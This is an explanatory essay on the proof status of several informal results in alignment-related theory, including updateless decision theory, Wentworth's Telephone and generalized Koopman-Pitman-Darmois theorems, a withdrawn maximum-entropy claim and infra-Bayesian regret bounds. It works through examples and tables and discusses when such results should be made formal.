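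They also strengthen the theorem. Orthogonality follows if the independence holds for all allowed distributions close enough to some particular one, because a polynomial that is zero throughout a small region is zero everywhere. The finite theorem now has two proofs by different people.

### UDT 1.01: five parts of ten

Updateless decision theory (UDT) describes agents that follow the plan they would have chosen before making any observations. The standard illustration is a bet on a fair coin. If it lands tails, a reliable predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, being willing to pay has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). Once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses the agent $100, but an updateless agent still pays, much as the infra-Bayesian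 agent in the earlier coin game kept saying "tails".

In a LessWrong comment, Appel, writing as Diffractor, says that UDT 1.1 optimizes the whole policy at once, instead of working out the best action on the fly as UDT 1.0 does. The difference matters when an agent has to coordinate with copies of itself. Suppose one copy sees the number 1, another sees 2, and they win a prize only if they press different buttons. A copy that considers only its own number has no reason to prefer either button, but a policy such as "left for 1, right for 2" wins every time.

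The difficulty with whole policies is that there are so many of them. An agent that receives ten yes-or-no signals can find itself in 1,024 situations. With two possible actions in each, it has 2¹⁰²⁴ policies to compare, which is more than 10³⁰⁸. Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01*, introduced the new series on 31 March 2024 as "my current best attempt" at adapting the theory to agents with limited computing power, "with an algorithm in the eighth post". This is how the series stood on 16 December 2025:

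| Part | Title | Comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/10 | The Story So Far | 4 |
| 2/10 | Local Affineness and Influence Measures | 0 |
| 3/10 | Plannable and Unplanned Observations | 0 |
| 4/10 | Essential Miscellanea | 0 |
| 5/10 | Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs | 0 |
| 6/10 to 10/10 | Not listed | |

The title of part 2 indicates one way to handle the huge number of policies. If expected utility is locally affine in the policy, the effects of small changes are additive, so an agent can consider its situations one at a time. The logical inductors of part 5, which Garrabrant and others introduced in 2016, are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them.

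After more than twenty months, the series was half complete, and the post that was supposed to contain the algorithm was not on the page. Appel may have added parts since. The page has no explanation for the gap, or of what the algorithm is meant to achieve beyond the general aim of the series. Without a stated guarantee, the one-line description of the algorithm gives readers no theorem to prove or refute.

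Appel published the 2020 proofs promptly, so the slower pace in 2024 was not habitual. Garrabrant may have finished sooner because of the paper draft, since publishing a mostly written theory in parts is easier than writing each part as it falls due.

### How numbering exposes a gap

Anyone who sees "5/10" at the end of a list knows that five parts are missing, without searching old comments for a promise or guessing how long "later" was supposed to be. Garrabrant's titles had no such numbers, so if the posts had stopped on 9 July 2021, the titles would not have shown that more was due. Readers would have had most of the definitions but no proof of the main theorem.

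This makes numbered series easy to criticize. If an author announces ten parts and writes five, readers can see that the series is unfinished, but the same five posts would look like a complete short series if no total had been announced. Any informal collection of unkept promises will therefore overrepresent numbered series. A missing post also does not necessarily mean a missing proof, since an author could merge the last five parts into two, or publish them as a paper, and still prove every result.

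A series stopping early is evidence of an error only if series with errors stop more often than sound ones. Suppose 20 of 100 series contain a false central result. If half of the false ones and half of the sound ones stop early, 10 of the 50 stopped series are false, the same 20% as before. If 15 of the 20 false ones stopped instead, the share would rise to 15 of 55, or 27%. Nobody seems to have measured the real rates. Authors sometimes stop because they find a mistake, as with the maximum-entropy proof announced in December 2022, but they also stop because they change jobs, lose interest or find a better approach.

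A proof in part 3 can rely on parts 1 and 2 but not on part 8. Any theorem with a full proof in the first five posts is therefore as well supported as when it was posted, whether or not the later parts appear, and readers can check the proof themselves.

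## The Telephone Theorem and the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem: sketches completed by other people

Garrabrant and Appel both set out to write their own proofs. In 2021, John Wentworth published two theorems about abstraction with fairly detailed proof sketches, and about a year and a half later three other researchers turned the sketches into formal proofs.

### What Wentworth wanted to describe

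An abstraction keeps a little information about something and discards the rest. A mouse running from a cat needs to know the cat's position and direction. It doesn't need to track every hair, because noise soon wipes out any effect a hair could have on the mouse. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world allows such summaries and that many different minds, including people and AI systems, will arrive at roughly the same ones. If so, researchers could hope to find human concepts inside an AI system and use them to specify what the system should do.

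Wentworth planned to test the hypothesis by computing the abstractions in a simulated world. Doing this directly is infeasible because, for a hundred patches of wood with ten possible states each, a full table of probabilities would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project update* (September 2021), Wentworth recounts a first attempt with linear approximations, which failed because nobody can tell from one small region of a chaotic system what information the chaos will destroy. Wentworth arrived at the two theorems while searching for a more compact description.

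### The Telephone Theorem

In the children's game of Telephone, players whisper a message down a line. *The Telephone Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) treats the physical world as a very long line of this kind. For example, heat from a toaster reaches a distant thermometer through many layers of air. Mathematically, the messages form a Markov chain *X*₀ → *X*₁ → *X*₂ → …, in which each message depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it.

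The theorem is about P(*X*₀ | *X*ₜ), the probabilities that someone who hears only message *t* should assign to the possible original messages. It has two parts:

- P(*X*₀ | *X*ₜ) contains everything in *X*ₜ that helps to predict *X*₀.
- As *t* grows, P(*X*₀ | *X*ₜ) converges in probability to a limit, so two players far down the line will almost always assign nearly the same probabilities.

The first part is close to a definition, but the second needs an argument. That argument uses the mutual information *I*(*X*₀; *X*ₜ), which measures in bits how much knowing *X*ₜ reduces the uncertainty about *X*₀.

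1. Passing a message on can't add information about the original, so *I*(*X*₀; *X*ₜ) never rises as *t* grows. It also can't fall below zero.
2. A quantity that never rises and has a floor must converge, provided it is finite to begin with. After some step it can therefore lose no more than a tiny amount *ε*, however long the line continues.
3. The loss between steps *t* and *t* + *k* equals the information that *X*ₜ would still give about *X*₀ to someone who already knew *X*ₜ₊ₖ. Far enough down the line, this too is at most *ε*.
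4. Hearing the earlier message as well would thus hardly change the probabilities of the player at *t* + *k*. But a player who knew both messages would use only the earlier one, since the later one is just a degraded copy. So P(*X*₀ | *X*ₜ) and P(*X*₀ | *X*ₜ₊ₖ) must be nearly equal.

As a small example, suppose the message is two binary digits, with all four combinations equally likely. Each player always passes on the first digit correctly but gets the second wrong 10% of the time.

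| Step | Chance that the second digit matches the original | Information about the original (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 90% | 1.53 |
| 2 | 82% | 1.32 |
| 5 | 66% | 1.08 |
| 10 | 55% | 1.01 |
| 20 | 51% | 1.00 |

The first digit never changes, so it preserves one bit of the original message. By step 20, a player who hears "11" knows that the first digit was originally 1 but knows almost nothing about the original second digit. The next player is in practically the same position.

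When some feature of one message equals some feature of the next, Wentworth calls the equality a deterministic constraint. In a sealed box of gas, the constraints include the total energy and the number of molecules, while chaos destroys the details of individual collisions. Constraints were attractive in practice because finding them means solving equations, which is much easier than adding up probabilities over an enormous number of combinations. Wentworth had found the condition for perfect conservation earlier but dropped it because it seemed to apply only to deterministic systems. Two and a half months later, Wentworth realized that any long chain must approach that condition.

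### A constraint that never quite holds

The constraints need to hold only in the limit, which Wentworth calls "the big loophole". Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match an original, with an independent random error of about 1 mm in each, and throws the original away. They then cut two copies of each copy, and so on. The chance that a string exactly matches its parent, or that two successive generations have exactly the same average length, is zero at every step. But the averages change less and less, because each generation averages over twice as many errors as the last. The average of the first generation misses the original length by about 0.71 mm, the second by about 0.87 mm, and the error never grows beyond 1 mm. Information about the original string therefore survives forever.

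The 2021 post proves only the case in which two successive messages contain exactly the same information about the original. Its appendix shows that this happens if and only if the messages share a deterministic constraint. For a chain that keeps losing a little information, like the strings or the second digit above, the post gives only the rough argument, not a proof. A reader pointed this out in a comment that also called the mathematics "pretty tautological", since it amounts to saying that you can't go on losing information forever. The theorem was "sketched" by the statuses defined earlier.

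A probability theorist could probably have closed the gap in an afternoon. A player who hears message *t* would learn nothing more about the original by also hearing every later message, so moving down the line is equivalent to losing information step by step. If the original message has finitely or countably many possible values, Lévy's downward theorem, a standard result, then guarantees that the probabilities converge.

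The Telephone Theorem doesn't imply that the surviving summary is small, because a line of perfect copyists satisfies it without discarding anything. It also concerns predicting only one thing, *X*₀, from evidence in different places. As the same reader noted, someone who wants to predict many distant things from nearby evidence may have to keep much more information.

### The generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem

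The second theorem is about how small a summary can be. Statisticians call a summary sufficient if it contains everything in the data that bears on some unknown quantity. Suppose ten light bulbs fail at random at an unknown constant rate *λ*, and they last *x*₁, …, *x*₁₀ hours. The probability density of these lifetimes is

*λ*e^(−*λx*₁) × … × *λ*e^(−*λx*₁₀) = *λ*¹⁰e^(−*λ*(*x*₁ + … + *x*₁₀)).

The likelihood depends on the lifetimes only through their sum, so anyone estimating *λ* needs only that sum and the number of bulbs, however many bulbs there are.

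Koopman, Pitman and Darmois showed in the 1930s that this convenience is rare. If the samples are independent and come from the same distribution, a summary of fixed size exists only when the distribution belongs to an exponential family, which means that it has the form

P(*x* | Θ) = (1/*Z*(Θ)) · exp(*f*(Θ) · Σ *g*(*xᵢ*)) · Π *h*(*xᵢ*).

Here Θ is the unknown quantity, *f* and *g* are fixed-length lists of functions, *h* doesn't involve Θ, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the bulbs, *f* is −*λ* and *g*(*x*) is *x*.

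Wentworth generalized the theorem to variables that may differ from one another and interact, as long as each interacts directly with only a few others. Suppose *D* numbers summarize everything that *n* variables reveal about Θ. Then

P(*X* | Θ) = (1/*Z*(Θ)) · exp(*U*(Θ) · Σ *gᵢ*) · *h* · Π *ψⱼ*,

where the sum covers the well-behaved factors of the distribution, and the product covers a limited number of exceptions *ψⱼ*, which can depend on Θ in any way. If the variables are independent, there are at most *D* exceptions. If each has at most *k* neighbors in the network, fewer than *k*²*D* variables are exceptional. With *k* = 6 and *D* = 10, that is fewer than 360, which hardly matters in a system of a million variables. A program could then store some functions *gᵢ* and a short list of weights in place of an astronomically large table.

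The proof is easiest to follow for independent variables. For each value of Θ, we take the logarithm of how much more probable it makes the data than a reference value does. Because the variables are independent, this is a sum with one term per variable, where each term is a list of numbers, one for each value of Θ. If *D* numbers summarize the data, small changes to the data can move the sum in at most *D* independent directions. We hold fixed up to *D* variables that together already produce as many of these directions as possible. No other variable can then move the sum in a new direction, so each one's effect is given by at most *D* numbers *gᵢ*(*xᵢ*), multiplied by weights that depend only on Θ. Undoing the logarithm gives the exponential form for every variable except those held fixed.

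### Conditions that readers found

This argument relies on directions of movement, so the summary has to vary smoothly with the data. A commenter on Wentworth's post showed that the theorem is false without this condition. Alternating the digits of two measurements, such as 0.123… and 0.456…, packs them into the single number 0.142536…, and the same trick works for any number of measurements. If the result counts as a one-dimensional summary, every distribution has one. Wentworth answered that the proof assumed differentiability, which rules out such tricks, and that the assumption was in a companion post. The theorem's statement did not include it.

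Another commenter noticed that, for the theorem to hold, the range of possible values must not depend on Θ. If samples are drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown *θ*, a single number, the largest sample, contains all the information in the data about *θ*, but the distribution isn't an exponential family. The 2023 formal statement excludes this case by requiring every factor to be positive.

Nate Soares of MIRI raised a different objection, about the theorem's usefulness, in a March 2023 review of Wentworth's work. Wentworth hoped that if only a little information travels far, the theorem would give a simple description of how local data relate to that information. Soares replied that the theorem assumes the data have a small summary, which is most of what needed explaining. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, shows that data about a small unknown can still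 require a large summary. Its center is a single unknown number, but a sufficient summary of *n* measurements has to keep essentially all *n* of them. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap and admitted that he had repeatedly confused having little information with having a small summary.

### The proofs of March 2023

Chan, Lang and Jenner published *Natural Abstractions* on 16 March 2023, with the full proofs in an accompanying technical document. Chan proved the Telephone Theorem, Lang proved the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, and Jenner wrote most of the main text. They discussed their understanding with Wentworth in person and shared a draft with him. Lang did the work in a training program for new alignment researchers, which may have helped provide the time for it.

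| Claim | Wentworth's posts | After March 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telephone Theorem, no further loss of information | Proved | Covered by the general proof |
| Telephone Theorem, gradual loss | Rough argument | Formal statement and full proof |
| Generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem | Detailed sketch, with smoothness assumed elsewhere | Formal statement and proof, some regularity conditions still to be clarified |
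| Far-traveling information is redundant | Sketch (2022) | Sketch |
| The smallest variable that makes the others independent is redundant | Informal argument (2022) | Informal argument |

The proof of the Telephone Theorem covers both discrete and continuous variables. Lang's version of the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem also applies to undirected networks. Wentworth hadn't written down that case, but it followed easily from the same strategy.

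Both of Wentworth's sketches therefore held up. The formal versions add conditions and fill in limits, but they keep the central ideas and the same general line of proof. This is weaker evidence that his sketches hold up in general, because the three started with the results that already had the most detailed arguments.

They also warned against treating the theorems as strong evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. None of the theorems shows that different minds learn the same abstractions, that abstractions form a discrete set rather than a continuum, or that the surviving summaries are small.

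By the time the proofs appeared, there may have been few people left to use them. In a later review of the post, one of the three was still proud of its breakdown of the claims but unsure how useful it had been, mostly because people seemed to discuss natural abstractions much less than before. Wentworth had been writing less about them, and newer research directions had drawn attention away.

### Redundant information

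The Telephone Theorem's summary depends on which chain of layers one draws through the world. This is awkward because different routes away from the toaster could give different abstractions. In February 2022 Wentworth proposed a definition without any chain, based on the idea that a good abstraction is information found in many places. The speed of a spinning gear qualifies because one can work it out from any small patch of the metal.

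Resampling can isolate such information. The procedure starts with the values of many variables and repeatedly picks one at random, replacing its value with a new one drawn using the probabilities implied by all the others. Any information about the original values that remains after many steps must have been redundant, because at every step the other variables had to be able to restore it. Chan, Lang and Jenner write the amount as *I*(*X*⁰; *X*^∞), the mutual information between the values at the start and after endless resampling.

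Suppose a coin lands heads and someone writes down the result. If the record is always right, resampling changes nothing, because the coin and the record each determine the other. If the record is wrong 10% of the time, each resampling has a 10% chance of introducing an error, like the second digit in the Telephone example. After ten resamplings, the latest value matches the original 55% of the time.

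The difficulty comes from infinite limits. Suppose we measure a stick's length 10,000 times, each time with an error of about 1 mm. We then repeatedly resample the length from the measurements and the measurements from the length. The length drifts by roughly 0.14 mm in the first 100 rounds, so the information is nearly intact, but after a million rounds it has drifted by about 14 mm. More measurements slow the drift, and infinitely many stop it. Whether the length counts as redundant therefore depends on whether the number of measurements or the number of rounds goes to infinity first. Wentworth left these subtleties aside and hoped a mathematician would sort them out.

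Nobody had proved the claims about redundancy by March 2023, as Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out in *Natural Abstractions*, and they gave only sketches. One claim is that any summary from the Telephone Theorem is a function of the redundant information. When the layers don't overlap, resampling one variable changes at most one of them, and the layers farther out still determine the summary, so the summary should survive the resampling. They were not sure that this could become a proof, partly because it was unclear in what sense the resampled values converge at all. A theorem about resampling, which has a separate history, came with a full proof in 2025.

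The first theorem in one of the 2022 posts was that resampling preserves locality, meaning that if the variables originally interact only with their neighbors, they still do so once we know what the resampling conserves. Wentworth told the three that the proof sketch was incorrect and that the theorem might be false. The error also left other claims without a written argument. The post's appendix uses locality to argue that distant variables are independent given the redundant information, and the maximum-entropy claim of December 2022 relied on it as well.

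### Soares's reconstruction

Soares had also tried to work out exactly what one of the resampling theorems claimed. The version that Wentworth supplied starts with an infinite collection of variables. Let *F* be everything about their values that survives resampling any one of them. Now list some of the variables in a sequence. The claim is that the variables beyond position *k* tell us less and less about any given feature of the system, beyond what *F* already tells us, as *k* grows. (The feature must have finite entropy, meaning that a finite number of bits describes it on average.)

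Soares first found a counterexample in which the sequence repeats a single variable forever. Such a sequence never gets farther away, so its information about that variable doesn't fade. Wentworth responded that the variables in the sequence must all be different, a condition that came out only through a persistent reader and a private conversation.

The next problem was harder to fix. The theorem needs infinitely many variables, and Soares built a second example in which the infinite case is not the limit of larger and larger finite ones. Wentworth corrected a sign but accepted the point. Soares did not publish the example, but the stick shows how this can happen. With any finite number of measurements, endless resampling eventually erases all information about the length, so *F* is empty. The last measurement still gives us information about the first, because both depend on the length.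 With infinitely many measurements, *F* contains the exact length, and once we know that, the measurements give us no more information about one another. The theorem holds in the infinite case, but with finitely many measurements, taking more brings it no closer to holding.

Soares didn't particularly doubt that the theorem was true, but thought this shortcoming was too serious for the theorem to serve its purpose, which was to explain concepts such as "window", because the world contains only finitely many windows. Soares thought a repaired version might still teach something, and that Wentworth's intuitions seemed good, but was annoyed at having to dig through the mathematics to discover how little of it supported the claims made in English. A commenter who had asked Wentworth about the work every month or two didn't feel misled, because Wentworth had always described the mathematics as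 not yet robust.

### Whether formality should have come sooner

Chan, Lang and Jenner argued that Wentworth should have moved to precise statements soon after introducing an idea, because writing a proof exposes mistakes and precise claims are easier to criticize. One counterexample refutes an exact claim, whereas a critic of a vague claim has to refute every reasonable reading of it. They didn't object to some people having ideas and others formalizing them, as long as there were people to do the formalizing. In this case, about a year and a half had passed before anyone took on that work.

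Wentworth's main reply was that a formal treatment should wait until the right formal setting is known. The theory would eventually need to handle finite approximations, and Wentworth didn't yet know how. A polished theorem about infinite limits might have become obsolete once someone found the right setting, so Wentworth had sketched the arguments at the level of detail likely to survive the change. Wentworth also thought that academic incentives push people toward work that is easy to defend, even when this gets in the way of finding out what is true. For example, a researcher may add an artificial assumption just to get a complete proof. Wentworth accepted part of the criticism, though, and remarked that it is hard to be precise and readable at once.

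Jenner agreed with much of this, and admitted to putting things in papers purely to make them defensible. The three had themselves advised people to work on finite systems, and on how minds represent abstractions, before formalizing more of the existing results. But Jenner thought that more precision than Wentworth used would reach useful, true results faster. Jenner argued that people can be precise without drifting into the wrong questions, and that people who are too imprecise sometimes think about important problems for years without getting a result that anyone can use. Jenner acknowledged that the best level of precision probably differs from person to person.

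The two 2021 theorems fit Wentworth's position fairly well. Their sketches were sound, and full proofs at the time would have done little for the finite case, which Wentworth later acknowledged was harder than expected. The redundancy claims fit Jenner's position better, since the argument for the locality theorem was faulty and other results already depended on it.

A precise statement also takes much less work than a full proof. The exact hypotheses of the theorem that Soares examined would have fit in a few lines, including the words "infinitely many" and "distinct". A reader interested in windows could then have seen the problem without a 36-hour investigation. But a precise statement alone would not have revealed the fault in the argument for locality, because finding it required someone to attempt a proof.

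## The maximum-entropy proof announced in December 2022

In December 2022 Wentworth announced a proof that once we know a system's natural abstractions, the remaining details are as random as they can be. By March 2023 Wentworth had told Chan, Lang and Jenner that the proof was wrong. Wentworth's two theorems from 2021, by contrast, held up under formal treatment.

### A die with a known average

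Suppose someone rolls a die many times and tells us only that the average was 4.5, where a fair die would give 3.5. Many different sets of probabilities would produce that average. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the set that leaves us most uncertain about the next roll, because any other choice assumes something we weren't told.

| Face | Fair die | Equal chances of 3 to 6 | Maximum entropy |
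| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16.7% | 0% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 0% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 25% | 11.4% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 25% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 25% | 24.0% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 25% | 34.7% |
| Average roll | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Entropy (bits) | 2.58 | 2.00 | 2.33 |

In the last column, each face is about 1.45 times as likely as the one before it. The probability of rolling *x* is e^(*λx*)/*Z*, with *λ* about 0.37 and *Z* chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. This distribution belongs to an exponential family, like that of the light bulbs in the previous section. The lecture notes *entropy maximization*, on a University of Michigan site, prove that such a distribution has higher entropy than any other that satisfies the same constraints. The difference in entropy is exactly the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For the third column,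 the difference is 0.33 bits.

The same numbers apply if we roll 1,000 fair dice and they happen to average 4.5: roughly 35% of them will very probably be sixes. The average is a high-level summary of the individual rolls, which are the low-level details.

### The claim

Wentworth conjectured that natural abstractions generally work like this. Let *X* be all the low-level variables of a system and *A* its abstractions. Then

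P(*X* | *A*) = (1/*Z*(*A*)) · P(*X*) · exp(*λ*(*A*) · Σ *fᵢ*),

where each *fᵢ* depends only on variable *i* and the variables that directly influence it, and *λ*(*A*) is a list of weights that the abstractions determine. For the dice, *fᵢ* is the number on die *i*.

It matters that a few sums of local terms are enough, because without that restriction the formula fits almost any distribution. For example, if we know how often five of a die's six faces come up, we also know the sixth, so maximizing entropy just returns the probabilities we started with. When a reader asked how the result would be useful, Wentworth answered that it would make abstractions much easier to compute and to compute with.

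### The two arguments of May 2022

In *Maxent and Abstractions*, posted on 18 May 2022, Wentworth offered two partial arguments and wrote that a fully satisfying general argument was still missing. Five days later, the claim was also a listed topic of the AXRP podcast interview *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022).

The first argument starts from the Telephone Theorem. A player far down the line doesn't know exactly what the previous player heard, so the later player's probabilities for the original message are an average of those the previous player might have had. Averaging never reduces entropy overall, but it preserves some expected values, such as the expected first digit in the earlier two-digit example. Wentworth reasoned that the entropy of everything else should rise to the maximum that the preserved values allow.

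Wentworth called this argument hand-wavy, but thought the result was easy to check numerically for small systems, and had done so. The main shortcoming listed in the post was that information in the Telephone Theorem travels along a single line, so there is no way to show that the preserved quantities are sums of local terms. This gap is serious because, under the theorem, all the probabilities eventually settle, so all expected values do too, and with that many constraints the maximum-entropy form holds trivially. Checking small systems is therefore weak evidence unless the number of constraints is also small.

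The second argument uses resampling and has four steps:

1. Start with a state *X*⁰ and resample for a very long time to get *X*. Only the redundant information *F* survives, so *X* follows the original distribution restricted to states with the same *F* as *X*⁰.
2. Given *X*⁰, the variables in *X* still interact only with their original neighbors.
3. If *F* is small, *X* is now a sparse network with a small summary. The generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem then gives it an exponential form, apart from a limited number of exceptional variables.
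4. Absorb some leftover factors into the functions *fᵢ*, ignore the exceptions, and the result is the formula above.

Wentworth listed two shortcomings: the exceptions, and the possibility that resampling and the Telephone Theorem might pick out different abstractions in realistic systems, where information fades slowly instead of being perfectly preserved or completely lost. The two methods agree in the ideal limit, but Wentworth had no efficient way to compute both sets of abstractions in a large system and compare them.

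Step 2 was not on the list of shortcomings. Wentworth introduced it with the words "It turns out that".

### The step that failed

Step 2 is the locality theorem from Wentworth's February 2022 post *Abstractions as Redundant Information*. As Chan, Lang and Jenner explain in *Natural Abstractions*, the maximum-entropy argument needed the redundant information to be low-dimensional and the resampled variables to still form a sparse network once we know the starting state. The second condition depended on the locality theorem and its faulty proof sketch.

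Without sparsity, step 3 establishes almost nothing, because the number of exceptions the theorem allows grows with the square of *k*, the largest number of neighbors any variable has. If knowing the starting state could connect every variable to every other, *k* would be about a million in a system of a million variables, and all of them could be exceptions.

Learning something about a system can create connections between distant parts of it. For example, suppose a loop of beads lies on a table, either around a thick post or beside it. The only rule is that each bead must stay close to its two neighbors. Resampling moves one bead at a time, and if the post is wide compared with the gaps between beads, no single move can carry the loop across it. Resampling therefore preserves the information about whether the loop encircles the post.

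If we fix two beads on opposite sides of the post, each half of the loop has to pass the post on the left or the right. Under the original rules, the side one half passes on is independent of the other's. But if we know that the loop doesn't encircle the post, both halves must pass on the same side. Someone who sees one half pass on the left can then infer that the other does too, even though the fixed beads separate them. The preserved information therefore links distant beads, which the locality theorem rules out.

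The loop also shows where the proof sketch is vulnerable. Wentworth argued that each variable, given all the others, depends only on its neighbors, which is true of the beads. He then applied the Hammersley-Clifford theorem, which turns this property into a description of the whole system as a network of local interactions. But the standard theorem normally requires every combination of values to be possible. In a finite system that meets this requirement, resampling eventually erases all information about the starting state, as Wentworth noted in the same post. So in finite systems, the standard theorem applies only when no information about the starting state is left to condition on.

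Wentworth was thinking of infinite systems, where the limits are harder to handle, so he may have found a different error. *Natural Abstractions* identifies the faulty theorem but not the faulty step. The bead example shows only that the locality theorem needs at least one more condition, and some version of the maximum-entropy claim may still be true.

The other requirement, a low-dimensional summary, also lacked a proof. The first part of the natural abstraction hypothesis is that small summaries carry the information relevant far away. In the February post, Wentworth had called this part "basically proven" if the post's arguments held up, but later agreed that this claim was too strong.

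### From "a satisfying proof" to an 80% chance of being false

About seven months after the May post, Wentworth reported in *The Plan − 2022 Update* having found "a satisfying proof of the maxent form for natural abstractions on Bayes nets". A Bayes net is a network whose arrows show which variables directly influence which. Wentworth wrote that the paper was on a to-do list, that interesting new uses for the result seemed to turn up every week or two, and that the immediate next step was to work out and implement the algorithms it implied.

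Readers of the May post would naturally have concluded that the missing general argument now existed. Readers of only the December post had even less reason for doubt, because it listed none of the earlier shortcomings. It also didn't state the theorem exactly, so readers couldn't tell whether the new proof had removed the exceptions or how it dealt with the size of the summary. A programmer who trusted the announcement might have spent weeks implementing algorithms for a form that abstractions may not have.

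Wentworth said that theory had advanced faster than expected and practical applications more slowly, which could be a sign that theory was losing touch with reality. The difference seemed to him too small to worry about yet. Commenters mostly asked about other parts of the plan, such as its alignment strategy and its forecasts of AI progress.

Chan, Lang and Jenner corrected the announcement in *Natural Abstractions*, published on 16 March 2023. Citing a private conversation with Wentworth, they reported that the proof was wrong, that he knew of no further evidence for the claim as stated, and that he put an 80% chance on the whole statement being false. Their appendix, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, adds that the generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem might not matter much for abstractions after all, and that readers might want to give it lower priority.

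The announcement was then 11 to 15 weeks old, depending on the day in December. The error could have been known only privately for at most that long, and probably for less, since the three wrote that Wentworth had told them "recently". When Wentworth found the mistake doesn't appear to be public. The locality theorem had been public for about thirteen months.

This correction came fairly quickly and was more useful than a bare retraction, because it identified the failed result and gave the author's estimate of how likely the claim was to be false. But it was hard to find. It appeared in a long review by other people, and the December post still has the original sentence with no note beside it. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* also had no correction as of July 2026, though a list at the foot of the page links to *Natural Abstractions*, so a persistent reader could learn of the error.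 The February post also has a warning that its proofs probably contain subtle errors. But Wentworth expected that a mathematician could patch them and that the results would hold in practice, so a reader who trusted that forecast would still have believed the locality theorem.

Wentworth publicly acknowledged the failure two months after the review, in a post of 15 May 2023 about a new theorem, noting in parentheses that the maximum-entropy form hoped for a year earlier probably doesn't work. This is close enough to a retraction to classify the claim as "withdrawn". It is not classified as "refuted" because nobody seems to have published a counterexample.

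The proof never appeared, so other researchers can't tell how far it went beyond the May argument or whether any of it is worth saving. By contrast, when Appel found the error in LF-duality, anyone could look up the step that failed.

### What replaced the claim

The May 2023 theorem avoids infinite resampling. After a fixed number of steps, a random change can spread only a limited distance through the network. Groups of variables that are far enough apart can't both be affected by the same change, so they are exactly independent given the starting state. Wentworth hoped to recover a weaker maximum-entropy form from this by dividing most of the system into large regions with gaps between them, then treating the regions as if they covered the whole system. This time the post labeled the idea speculative and called the approximation extremely sketchy.

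In the next yearly plan, *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth mainly uses the "natural latent", a different way of defining the information that parts of a system share. The section on what the research should eventually produce describes a theorem that would match structures inside a trained system to abstractions in its environment, but doesn't mention the maximum-entropy form. Maximum entropy appears earlier in the plan, in a passage by Soares about gas molecules. Someone who knows only the average energy of a gas can do no better than the standard maximum-entropy distribution of molecular speeds. This result is ordinary physics and doesn't depend on the withdrawn proof.

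By September 2025 the question had also changed. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one agent can be sure that its internal concepts are functions of another's, given that both make the same predictions. Their conditions apply to the concepts themselves and don't require the low-level details to follow an exponential family.

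## Regret bounds announced in a comment and proved in later papers

Kosoy announced two results about infra-Bayesian learning in a footnote to a comment under a job advertisement, an even less formal place than the yearly plan in which Wentworth announced the incorrect maximum-entropy proof. The footnote contained neither a proof nor a promise of one. Full proofs of both results appeared in a master's thesis in 2024.

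### Regret with two arms

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several "arms" and receives a random reward. Suppose arm A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and arm B pays 1 with probability 0.5, but the agent doesn't know these numbers. Over 1,000 rounds, someone who knew them would always choose A and earn 600 on average. The agent's regret is that average minus its own expected total. An agent that alternates between the arms earns 550 on average, so its regret is 50.

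A better strategy is to test both arms equally often and then stay with whichever paid more.

| Tests of each arm | Regret from testing | Chance of settling on B | Total expected regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 33% | 33 |
| 100 | 10 | 8% | 16 |
| 400 | 40 | 0.2% | 40 |

Theorists mostly care about how regret grows with the number of rounds, *n*. An agent that never learns has regret that grows in proportion to *n*. Good algorithms keep regret roughly proportional to √*n*, so a hundred times as many rounds lead to only about ten times the regret.

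If A is better than B by a fixed gap *g*, regret can grow even more slowly. The agent needs about (log *n*)/*g*² tries of B to be confident enough that B is worse, and each try adds *g* to the regret, so the total is about (log *n*)/*g*. But when the gap is as small as 1/√*n*, the agent can't reliably tell the arms apart within *n* rounds, and choosing the worse one every time gives a regret of *n* × 1/√*n* = √*n*. A guarantee that covers every possible gap therefore can't be better than about √*n*.

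### Arms with sets of distributions

In the infra-Bayesian version, each arm has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrates this with a town setting its traffic lights. One road leads from a residential neighborhood to the beach, another to the cinema, and a third crosses both. The residents' average number of leisure trips is fixed, but the split between beach and cinema is unpredictable and may depend on the lights.

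Suppose there are 600 leisure trips a day, 500 other drivers use the crossing road, and each light has a 60-second cycle. A driver who faces 30 seconds of red per cycle waits 7.5 seconds on average (a one-half chance of meeting a red light, times an average wait of 15 seconds). The average is 3.3 seconds for a 20-second red and 13.3 seconds for a 40-second red. The total waiting times for two of the possible settings are:

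| Red light for beach and cinema drivers | Everyone goes to the beach | Everyone goes to the cinema | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 and 30 seconds | 200 minutes | 200 minutes | 200 minutes |
| 20 and 40 seconds | 172 minutes | 272 minutes | 272 minutes |

The agent values each setting by its worst case. If these two were the only settings available, it would choose equal lights and measure regret against that setting's worst case, 200 minutes a day. It would therefore have no regret about using equal lights on a day when everyone goes to the beach, even though the other setting would have saved 28 minutes.

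If the agent has more settings to choose from, it also has to learn how many trips of each kind there are. With the numbers above, 40-second reds for leisure drivers at both intersections are better than equal lights, because the total is about 189 minutes however the residents divide their trips. If leisure trips outnumbered trips on the crossing road by more than 2.8 to 1, 20-second reds at both intersections would instead be better than equal lights.

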